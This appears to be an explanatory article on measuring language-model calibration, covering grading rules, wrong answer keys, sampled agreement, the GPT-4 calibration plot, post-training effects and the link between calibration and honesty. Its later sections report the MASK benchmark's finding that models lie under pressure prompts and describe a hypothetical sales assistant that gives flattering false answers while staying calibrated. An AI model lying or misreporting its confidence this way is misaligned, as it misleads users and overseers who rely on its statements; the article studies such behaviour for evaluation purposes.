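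The wording of a correct answer could affect stated confidence more than whether the answer was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. The models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative. When Kim and Kang used that alternative as the correct answer, it received slightly less confidence than the plausible wrong answer.

The models did reject obviously unsuitable answers, with an average confidence of 0.183 when the inserted answer belonged to a different question. The small difference of 0.056 also comes mainly from hard questions, because the comparison included only questions that another model had answered wrong. The tested models answered only 24% of those questions correctly, so they often knew little that would help them tell the answers apart.

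### Rules for grading answers

Changing the grading rule can change a calibration score even if the model stays the same. Under exact match, an answer is correct only if it equals an accepted answer after minor clean-up, such as converting capitals to lowercase. "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" fails if the answer key lists only "1869". A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the listed one, but this includes "either 1859 or 1869".

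Kim and Kang used such a containment rule in their main experiment, then repeated the evaluation with exact match, leaving out TruthfulQA, where exact match accepted fewer than 5% of answers. On the other datasets, average accuracy fell from 49% to 39%. In the bare context, token confidence was low and stated confidence was high, so the drop brought accuracy closer to token confidence and further from stated confidence. The difference between their ECEs shifted by 0.181 in favor of token confidence. In the Guess slot, both kinds of confidence were already too high, so the stricter rule raised both ECEs by about the same amount, and the difference changed by only 0.005.

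Some studies instead grade answers by counting the words they share with the key. ROUGE-L, a common score of this kind, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research on uncertainty in language models, note that one influential study accepted answers with a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. With "1869" as the key, "It opened in 1869" scores 0.40 and passes, while the equally correct "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" scores 0.29 and fails because it is longer.

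If a grading rule rejects long answers, any confidence measure that falls with length will seem good at detecting errors. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing a favorable grading rule. They compared 14 ways of estimating uncertainty, including two that measured only length. Their reference grading averaged the results from several language models acting as graders. Answer length ranked among the top three methods in 31% of cases under the reference grading and in 56% under the rule that favored it most. For the probability of an answer's least likely token, the share rose from 12.5% to 50%.

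### Errors by model graders

A language model can recognize that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, but it makes mistakes. Tian and colleagues first used GPT-3.5 to grade answers, then switched to GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5's grades often differed from a human grader's. A model's grade can also change with its prompt, or when it grades the same answer again.

Random grading errors move measured accuracy toward 50%. If a model's true accuracy is a and the grader reverses each label with probability p, then on average:

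measured accuracy = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

With p = 0.05, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a measured accuracy of 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 10% has a measured accuracy of 14%. If both models are overconfident, the stronger one looks more overconfident than it is, and the weaker one looks less overconfident than it is.

Random errors also move AUROC toward 0.5. Ielanskyi and colleagues give this formula:

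measured AUROC = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74. The formula is exact for large samples only when half the answers are correct, and the loss is greater when the split is uneven. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. The grader marks 90 correct answers as wrong and 10 wrong answers as correct. Half of the 180 answers labeled wrong are actually correct, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.74, while the formula gives 0.90.

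Random grading errors do not change the ranking of methods on a large test, because they reduce every method's advantage over chance by the same proportion. Errors that depend on the answer, such as rejecting correct answers because they are long, can change the ranking even on a large test. Random errors can also change it on a small test. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the AUROC from a single model grader had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and that averaging the AUROCs from four different graders cut the standard deviation roughly in half.

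### Wrong answer keys

Even a perfect grader gives wrong labels if the answer key is wrong. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions correctly with a confidence of 1, but the key is wrong for ten of them. The grader marks 90 answers as correct, so the model appears overconfident by 10 percentage points and has an ECE of 0.10. It would get an ECE of 0 if it stated a confidence of 0.90 in every answer, even though all its answers are correct.

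Humanity's Last Exam is hard enough that experts disagree about some of its answers. The *Nature* paper on the benchmark reports an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions after two rounds of checks, and about 18% for a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement does not prove that the answer key is wrong, because the checking expert can be mistaken. But if 15.4% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with complete certainty would have a calibration error of about 15%.

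Wrong answer keys affect strong models more, because a model's wrong answer is usually marked wrong whether or not the key is correct. Suppose 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model is as accurate on those questions as on the rest, and its wrong answers never match a wrong key. Its true accuracy is then its measured accuracy divided by 0.846. For o1, this raises accuracy from 8.0% to 9.5%, which hardly affects its calibration error of 83%. For the leading model of November 2026, accuracy rises from 54.8% to 64.8%, so about 10 points of its 39% calibration error could come from wrong keys.

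Errors in the answer key can also make a model's discrimination look worse than it is. If a model with 60 correct and 40 wrong answers has an AUROC of 1, but the key marks six of the correct answers wrong, those six look like confident mistakes and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.93.

### Measuring calibration with sampled agreement

Measuring confidence by sampled agreement requires a grader to decide which answers mean the same thing and whether the chosen answer is correct. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed Sem-ECE in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They ask a model each question 50 times, use GPT-5.4 to group the responses by meaning, and take the most common answer's share of the responses as the model's confidence in that answer.

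This share is too high on average, because the method uses the same responses to select an answer and to measure its frequency. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. One answer will usually lead by chance, and the leading answer's share averages 0.62 with ten responses and 0.56 with 50. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a held-out version, which selects the answer using 25 responses and measures its share in the other 25. In this example, the held-out share averages 0.5.

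Wang and colleagues compared both versions with stated confidence for five commercial models on SimpleQA, PopQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Held-out agreement had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other three. When a response contained no readable confidence, they recorded 100%, which puts stated confidence at a disadvantage by worsening its overconfidence. They also averaged stated confidence over all 50 responses, including those that gave a different answer from the one they graded, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

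A lower ECE than stated confidence is also a modest result here, because a constant confidence of 0.5 would have had a lower ECE than stated confidence or either version of agreement in all 15 combinations. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 10.1% of the time, so a constant 0.5 would have had an ECE of 0.40, compared with 0.45 for held-out agreement and 0.68 for stated confidence. The comparison does not include AUROC, which would measure how well agreement identifies errors.

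### Consistent answers that are wrong

Chen and colleagues object that agreement measures how consistent a model is, not whether it is correct. If a model always says that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, its agreement is 1 even though every answer is wrong. Taking more samples only measures that misplaced confidence more precisely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and it shows in their results. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement of 0.835 on SimpleQA but an accuracy of only 48.2%. Its stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.203 compared with 0.345 for held-out agreement. Mistral's model answered only 5.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, but its average held-out agreement was about 0.73. Wrong answer keys could explain only a small part of that gap.

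Supporters of agreement can reply that it often separates right answers from wrong ones well enough to be useful. On GSM8K math problems, Xiong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.927 for agreement and 0.548 for stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning. Incorrect calculations often give different results each time, while correct ones give the same result. On professional law questions, the AUROC of agreement was only 0.656.

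Chen and colleagues answer that a high AUROC can hide the most dangerous errors, since easier cases dominate the average. An invented example illustrates the problem:

| Sampled agreement | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 25 |

Even with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.81, a user who accepts only answers with perfect agreement still gets 15 errors in 75 answers. Agreement can't separate these errors from the correct answers, because it is the same for all 75. To find them, the user needs information that varies among the 75 answers, such as the result of checking each one against a reliable source.

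Chen and colleagues go further and argue that most methods for estimating uncertainty, including P(True), are forms of clustering that measure only internal consistency. Their experiment with Qwen2.5-32B gives this claim limited support. They compared the answers rated most uncertain by P(True) and by two methods based on repeated samples. If each method selected the 100 most uncertain answers out of 1,000, the reported overlap means that any two methods would share about 15 to 37 answers, compared with 10 by chance. The methods therefore respond to partly different signals, and one may detect a repeated error that another misses.

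## What did the GPT-4 calibration plot show about post-training?

The plot showed that on some multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters closely matched its accuracy before post-training but matched it less closely afterwards. Post-training turns a text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. The plot appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and became the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) damages calibration. RLHF trains a model to produce responses that score highly on a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences.

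### The two panels

The plot consists of two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU, a test with four options per question. The left panel shows the base model, which has an ECE of 0.007 and bars that follow the diagonal closely. The right panel shows the post-trained model, which has an ECE of 0.074 and bars that depart from the diagonal most at confidences of about 0.6 to 0.9.

In the GPT-4 plot, confidence means the probability the model gives to an answer letter, and the bins include all four letters, not just the one the model would choose. If the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the question adds four entries to the bins. This makes the plot's expected calibration error (ECE) hard to compare with the usual ECE, which counts only the chosen answer.

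Suppose a model puts all its probability on one letter and has accuracy a. A quarter of the points have confidence 1 and accuracy a. The others have confidence 0, but a fraction (1 − a)/3 of them are correct. The ECE over all four letters is therefore:

¼ × (1 − a) + ¾ × (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2

GPT-4's base model answered 86.4% of all MMLU questions correctly, and OpenAI found that the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. With 86.4% accuracy, a model that put all its probability on one letter per question would have an ECE of 0.068 over all letters. Its usual ECE would be 1 minus its accuracy, or 0.136, which is twice as large. The post-trained model's reported ECE of 0.074 is about as large as complete certainty in every answer would produce, even though it looks small. The right panel has bars at intermediate confidences, so the model wasn't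 completely certain of every answer, but the plot doesn't show how many points each bar represents.

Because the plot includes all four letters, it also can't show overall overconfidence or underconfidence. The four probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one letter is correct, so mean confidence and mean accuracy are both 0.25. If the high probabilities are too high, the low ones must be too low.

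OpenAI did not plot confidence stated in words, and it did not test free-form answers or other models. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of any earlier fine-tuning.

### How readers interpreted the plot

Some readers thought the plot measured the confidence GPT-4 stated in its answers. In *GPT-4*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter assumed that OpenAI had asked the model for an answer and then for the probability that it was correct. On this reading, the post-trained model exaggerated its confidence "because it thinks that will trick you into giving it higher reward". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied that calibration would almost always refer to the model's token probabilities, and the plot's caption confirms that it does here. Christiano also expected stated confidence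 to be much worse calibrated, and about equally so before and after post-training, but the plot can't test this.

The same confusion arose over GPT-4's forecasts of real events. In the comments on *Are language models good at making predictions*, gwern connected the plot to a study in which GPT-4's stated forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.07 for human forecasters. The forecasts clustered around 60%, which gwern took to mean that training had made the model noncommittal. But the plot shows token probabilities, not stated forecasts. If post-training made token probabilities more extreme, that would not explain why the stated forecasts stayed near the middle.

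In a 2023 thread, a social media user concluded from the left panel that the problem of models making things up would be "quite easy to solve", because people could ask a model for its confidence and ignore low-confidence answers. The user acknowledged that calibration was bad after post-training, and was right that the base model's probabilities contained useful information, since accuracy rose with confidence across the panel.

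The proposed solution goes well beyond this evidence. Asking the model for its confidence produces a different number from the one in the plot, and most users had access to the post-trained model, not the base model. On a multiple-choice test, the model also picks from four given options, whereas in ordinary use it can invent a name or a reference.

Even good calibration leaves errors among the confident answers. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time, so a rule of accepting only high-confidence answers can work for one model and fail badly for another.

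### Why next-token training favors calibration

During pretraining, a model is penalized according to the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, and it is a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Suppose that in texts resembling a certain exam question, the next token is "B" 70% of the time. A model that gives "B" a probability of p has an expected penalty of:

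−0.7 × ln p − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

If "B" is the answer in 70% of the training texts, a model's expected log loss is lowest when it gives "B" a probability of 0.7. The loss is 0.61 there and 0.93 at a probability of 0.95. If the texts usually give the correct answer, that probability is also a good estimate of the probability that B is correct.

The prompt still has to make a letter the natural next token. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separated two factors:

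P(letter) = P(reply starts with a letter) × P(letter, given that it does)

If a base model starts its reply with an answer letter 30% of the time, and chooses B in 80% of those cases, the probability of "B" is 24%. He et al. found that base Llama models were underconfident for this reason when the prompt contained only the question. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised the probability of starting with a letter to nearly 100%, and the models became well calibrated.

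### How post-training can disturb it

Ideally, post-training would change only the first factor, so that the model answers in the requested format but is no more certain of its choice. He et al. found that it changed both. They compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the tuned versions Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat on seven tasks. Every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model, and adding solved examples to the prompt barely helped.

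Rewarding correct answers is enough to cause this. Christiano gave the example of a model that considers A 80% likely to be correct and B 20% likely. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, answering A with probability π earns on average:

0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.6π

The reward is highest when π = 1, so the model should always answer A. This is also what a user would want from a model that can give only one letter. But the probability of writing "A" then no longer estimates the probability that A is correct. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion called the loss of calibration "a bad sign for alignment in general". The example shows that a model can lose calibration without becoming less truthful, although developers lose a convenient source of calibrated probabilities.

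In practice, RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps π below 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that this penalty itself introduces a bias. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy satisfies:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose the original model's odds of producing A over B are 4 to 1, and human raters also prefer A in 80% of comparisons. The standard reward model represents the raters' preference as a reward difference of ln 4. With β = 1, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94 for A. With β = 0.5, they become 64 to 1, or 0.98. Both probabilities are higher than the raters' 80%. In extreme cases the minority answer almost disappears, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

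Reward models can also favor confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses in which people had preferred one to the other, and attached random confidence scores that were either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO, a language model that can serve as one.

| Choice | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
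|---|---|---|
| High score over low score, same better response | 97% | 60% |
| High score over low score, same worse response | 87% | 59% |
| Worse response over better one, no scores | 8% | 25% |
| Worse response with high score over better one with low score | 59% | 36% |

ArmoRM gave higher scores to responses that expressed high confidence, almost regardless of their quality, while Tulu-2-DPO's bias was much weaker. Leng and colleagues also found that the confidence stated in two models' responses was higher after preference training. This helps explain overconfidence in models' written responses, but not the GPT-4 plot, which did not use stated confidence.

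### What temperature scaling can restore

If post-training makes all the probabilities more extreme in the same way, temperature scaling can reverse the change. With raw scores zᵢ and a temperature T, the rescaled probabilities are:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a base model gives four answer letters probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. If post-training triples the raw scores, the highest probability rises to 0.976. Dividing the new scores by a temperature of T = 3 restores the original probabilities. He et al. note that in 2022 Saurav Kadavath and others had effectively reduced the miscalibration of tuned models with a single preset temperature.

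Temperature scaling can't change which letter ranks first on a question, so accuracy stays the same. With four options instead of two, it can slightly change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, because an answer's new probability also depends on how the rest is divided among the other options. At T = 2, an answer at 0.60 falls to 0.55 if one other option has the remaining 0.40, while an answer at 0.75 falls to 0.50 if the other three options split the rest equally. But if the model assigns the same four probabilities on a question it gets right and one it gets wrong, its two answers stay tied at any temperature.

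### The same test on other models

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) repeated OpenAI's test on open models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen and Google. It used four multiple-choice datasets: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and GPQA. Each prompt contained three solved examples, and the software restricted the reply to the answer letters.

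Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with a higher ECE in most model families. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter for almost every question, a pattern Müller and colleagues call polarization. The Mistral models were an exception.

A polarized model's confidence is always close to 1, so its usual ECE is close to 1 minus its accuracy. Müller and colleagues found higher ECEs on harder datasets and concluded that token probabilities become unreliable on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Lower accuracy alone would produce this pattern in the polarized models.

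They also argue that recalibration can't help a polarized model, because its scores no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is true if the scores are identical. But probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look the same on a reliability diagram, and a suitable temperature can separate them again. Temperature scaling worked on earlier models, which suggests that some of the ranking can survive tuning. Comparing AUROC before and after tuning would test this. Müller and colleagues tabulate those values but do not use them to judge the methods.

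Among the reasoning models, the probabilities collapsed onto one letter in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral. They remained spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, where calibration was about as good as in the base models or better. Müller and colleagues observed that gpt-oss and Magistral settled on an answer early in their reasoning, while the other two considered several options. They suggest that differences in training are the most plausible cause, but they could not test this because the developers have not disclosed how they trained the models. The developer alone can't explain the collapse, since it occurred in Mistral's reasoning model but not in its instruction-tuned models.

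For a reasoning model, a collapsed probability is also weaker evidence of damage. The model writes the final letter after its reasoning, so if the reasoning ends with "the answer is B", the probability of "B" should be close to 1 whether or not B is correct. Any remaining uncertainty appears when different runs reach different conclusions. In the same study, agreement among ten sampled responses was well calibrated for both tuned and reasoning models. However, Wang and colleagues found large errors in confidence measured this way on harder factual questions.

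### Restoring calibration with more training

Further training can change the probabilities in ways that a single temperature can't. Xiao, Hou and colleagues found preference collapse in versions of Llama 3.1, Vicuna, Olmo 2 and Mistral (*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, ICML 2025). Müller and colleagues got a different result for Mistral, possibly because the two studies used versions that were trained differently.

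Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on questions and answers with an added penalty for calibration error. They distinguish a "calibratable" regime, where the ECE can fall to zero without any loss of accuracy, from a "non-calibratable" regime, where lowering it further makes the model less accurate. They place preference-trained models in the first regime and argue that too much fine-tuning moves a model into the second. If they are right, the damage to calibration from ordinary preference training is reversible. A low ECE after this fine-tuning would still not show that the model can identify its errors.

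Another method, from He et al., adjusts a tuned model's probabilities toward those of its base model, using a few examples from each task. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the base model to recalibrate the tuned one. Both methods require access to the base model, which developers of commercial systems rarely provide.

### Is RLHF the cause?

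Studies that separate the stages of post-training do not consistently show that RLHF causes the loss of calibration. He et al. tested seven-billion-parameter Llama models after each stage. Confidence rose after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and again after training on human preferences, whether or not accuracy changed. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same proper scoring rule as pretraining, but this encourages calibration only on the example responses, which may not resemble exam questions.

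*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a clearer difference between the stages. It compared a base Mistral model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The study grouped answers by meaning instead of using the probabilities of letters, which may be why supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration less than in He and colleagues' tests.

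Evidence from GPT-3 points the other way. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, by researchers at the company Conjecture, compared text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, with text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. The supervised model had a stronger tendency to put very high probability on one output, and in some cases the RLHF model's outputs were more varied than a base model's. The comparison did not measure whether the probabilities matched accuracy.

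Fine-tuning can improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration worsened on some datasets but improved on more.

The chat format might also contribute, because tuned models often begin with a word such as "Certainly" instead of an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask whether tuned models are miscalibrated in general or only in this format. They say earlier work had tested these models only in chat format. But in tests by He and colleagues, overconfidence appeared with both plain exam prompts and conversational ones, so the format can't be the whole cause.

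The claim that "RLHF destroys calibration" is therefore too broad. Post-training often makes the probabilities of answer letters too extreme on multiple-choice questions, but supervised fine-tuning can do this too, and it doesn't happen in every tuned model. "Destroys" would be accurate only if the probabilities no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's plot isn't enough to establish this for GPT-4, because it shows neither the AUROC nor the result of rescaling the probabilities.

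## Is a well-calibrated model an honest one?

Not necessarily, because a model can lie and still be perfectly calibrated. Accuracy, calibration and honesty are three different comparisons:

| Property | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model's statements with the facts |
| Calibration | The model's confidence with how often it is right |
| Honesty | The model's statements with what it internally represents as true |

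Suppose Model C is a sales assistant that internally represents the right answers to 100 questions about a product. It answers 70 correctly and gives a false, more flattering answer to the other 30, and it reports a confidence of 0.70 every time. Model D always gives the answer it represents as most likely. It reports its internal confidence, which is 0.90 on each of 100 questions, but only 60 of its answers are right.

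| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 60 |
| Answers the model represents as false | 30 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Internal confidence | 1 for 70 answers, 0 for 30 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated but lied 30 times. Its stated confidence was also misleading, because it could have told the user exactly which answers were false. Model D is honest but badly calibrated. Calibration metrics can't detect this difference in honesty, because they use only a confidence and a correctness label for each answer.

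Honesty and calibration are still connected. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a score for stated confidence mixes two questions: whether the model is internally uncertain, and whether it says so accurately. For a group of answers, the gap splits into two parts:

stated confidence − accuracy = (stated − internal confidence) + (internal confidence − accuracy)

Model D's gap of 0.30 comes entirely from the second part. If another model stated 0.90 but had an internal confidence of 0.60 and was right 60% of the time, it would have the same ECE. Its gap would come entirely from the first part, however, and unlike Model D, it would be misreporting its uncertainty.

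### What "know what they know" meant

The best-known claim about self-knowledge comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. These researchers, at the company Anthropic, mainly studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They measured three kinds of confidence:

- *Probabilities of answer letters.* On multiple-choice questions, the largest models were well calibrated. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse.
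- *P(True) for the model's own answers.* Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than average.
- *P(IK), short for "I know".* This is the output of a classifier added to the model. The researchers trained it to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly.

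The P(IK) classifier comes closest to the claim in the title. It had an AUROC of 0.864 on the trivia questions it was trained for, but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a task in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. Its Brier score on LAMBADA was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would give.

P(IK) did change with information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

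A classifier can also predict success by learning which questions are hard for any model, which would not be self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of equal size trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model's P(IK) was about 0.06 higher on the questions it alone got right than on those only the other got right. This is evidence of some knowledge specific to the model, but the effect is small.

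"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" uses "honesty" as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. Any result about calibration therefore counts as a result about honesty, which makes it easy to cite the paper as evidence for kinds of honesty it did not test. The paper treats self-knowledge only as a prerequisite for honesty, and it says it does not address models that learn to deceive. To support a claim of honesty, an experiment would have to show that when P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, is low, the model still reports low confidence even if a confident answer would be rewarded.

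### "Honest" and "arrogant" confidence

Ni and colleagues asked in their title whether models are "more honest" in their token probabilities or in the confidence they state in words. They mainly measured whether confidence matched correctness, which does not test honesty, because a model that sincerely says it is certain but answers wrongly scores badly.

Ni and colleagues also ran a more direct test, correlating the models' use of the words "certain" and "uncertain" with the token confidence of the same answers. Across four models and three question sets, the rank correlations were between 0.13 and 0.38, where 0 means no relationship. They concluded that models have difficulty expressing their internal confidence in words.

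The correlation between ChatGPT's token confidence and its stated certainty looks much stronger in averages. It was 0.22 across individual answers to Google search questions, but 0.95 across the averages of ten bins sorted by token confidence. ChatGPT said "uncertain" more often when its token confidence was low, but you could infer little from the word about any single answer.

The low correlations have two possible explanations besides unfaithful reporting. A model limited to two words can't reproduce a full ranking of its answers by confidence. Llama 2 used "uncertain" for 19% of its answers, so even a perfect match with token confidence would have given a correlation of only about 0.7. The actual correlation was 0.24. Token confidence is also an imperfect measure of internal uncertainty, because it depends on how the answer and the prompt are phrased.

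The image model Qwen2-VL-2B showed a clearer mismatch. Its stated confidence was nearly constant, but a score from inside the model detected its errors well. Even this does not prove dishonesty, because the process that writes the confidence may not be able to use the information behind that score.

In *MSQA*, Chen and colleagues described models with a high ECE as showing "language arrogance". Arrogance suggests that a model has reason to doubt its answer and ignores it. A high ECE does not show this, since Model D has a high ECE but no internal doubt. Repeated answers would be better evidence. If a model answered a question five times, gave a different answer each time, and always stated 95% confidence, its stated confidence would conflict with its behavior. Chen and colleagues measured both confidence and variation between repeated answers, but reported them separately.

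### A direct test of lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) tests honesty by comparing what models say under pressure with what they say when asked neutrally. It counts a statement as a lie if the statement contradicts the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true, which separates lies from honest mistakes.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

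1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. It may ask for a press statement in which the truth would be inconvenient, for example.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

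Evasive responses and cases in which the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies. The table shows results for five of the models, in percent. Accuracy measures whether the model's beliefs match the facts. The last column, calculated from the published figures, excludes evasions and cases without a consistent belief.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Lies among honest statements and lies |
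|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1 | 21.6 | 28.0 | 56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 49 |

Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were almost equally accurate, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to honesty under pressure. Lying was more common when the researchers repeated each pressure prompt ten times, with GPT-4o lying at least once on 63.0% of the examples.

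Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The second result needs care because the honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can score well without making many honest statements. Llama 3.2 1B scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (86.9% against 73.4%), mainly because it rarely both held a consistent belief and took a clear position on it. When only honest statements and lies are counted, Llama's share of lies was higher than Claude's.

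Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the cases in which a model had no belief. The negative correlation became weaker, and it disappeared when they counted lies over ten runs. The results are better evidence that honesty doesn't increase with model size than that it decreases.

### Objections to the test

The main difficulty is establishing what a model believes. MASK defines belief as consistent answers to neutral questions, so it compares one kind of output with another. A model that gave the same false answer in both would count as honest but inaccurate, whatever it represented internally.

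Random answers would rarely pass the consistency check for yes-or-no propositions. Three random answers agree a quarter of the time, and if the answers to the other two, indirect questions each have an even chance of fitting, all five are consistent only about 6% of the time. The check is weaker evidence of how strongly the model holds a belief, since a model that leans moderately toward one answer can also pass. MASK's "situation-provided facts" examples avoid much of this problem because the prompt gives the model the true information while encouraging it to tell the user something else.

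Intent is also hard to establish. Ren and colleagues built it into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. A critic could argue that a model writing a misleading press statement is following instructions or playing a role, and that the person who wrote the prompt is the one deceiving. But readers would be misled either way, and the benchmark excludes obviously fictional settings.

Two checks support the scoring. Human labels matched the automated result on 86.4% of 150 examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement was true, and its answer matched the benchmark's label 83.6% of the time. The second check shows that the model could recognize the falsehood on rereading it, but not that it represented the statement as false while writing it.

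MASK tests statements of fact, not confidence, and it does not cover misleading omissions. A similar design could test whether a model reports its uncertainty honestly. If a model stated 0.60 confidence in an answer when asked neutrally but 0.95 when a sales prompt rewarded reassurance, it would be misreporting its confidence, whichever number was closer to its accuracy.

### Why a calibrated base model must state falsehoods

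One kind of calibration makes hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, unavoidable in base models. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this for models trained on error-free text.

The theorem is not about the probability that an answer is correct. Its notion of calibration compares how often a model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in real text. Let g(y) be the probability that the model generates statement y, and p(y) the probability of y in new text from the same source as the training text. The model is calibrated if, for every value z:

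average of p(y) over the statements with g(y) = z equals z

Statements that the model generates one time in a million must therefore occur, on average, one time in a million in real text.

The falsehoods arise from facts that no rule can predict, such as the birthday of an obscure person. Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one of that person's birthday. A statistical estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good then implies that about 20% of the birthday mentions in new text will be for people whose birthdays the training text did not contain.

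If the model generated only birthdays from its training text, it would produce them 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as often as they occur in new text. For the model to be calibrated, about 20% of its birthday statements must be about unseen birthdays. Nothing in the training text indicates those dates, so about 364 out of 365 of these statements are false. The model's hallucination rate is therefore close to 20%.

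The general result has this form:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − error terms

The error terms determine whether the bound is useful. In the 2023 version, one of them is 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, for a guarantee that holds with 99% probability. For birthdays this is 300 / 364 = 0.82, so the bound is useless for this example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reduced this term to 2 / 364 = 0.005 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. With a billion training examples, their bound for a calibrated model is about 19%.

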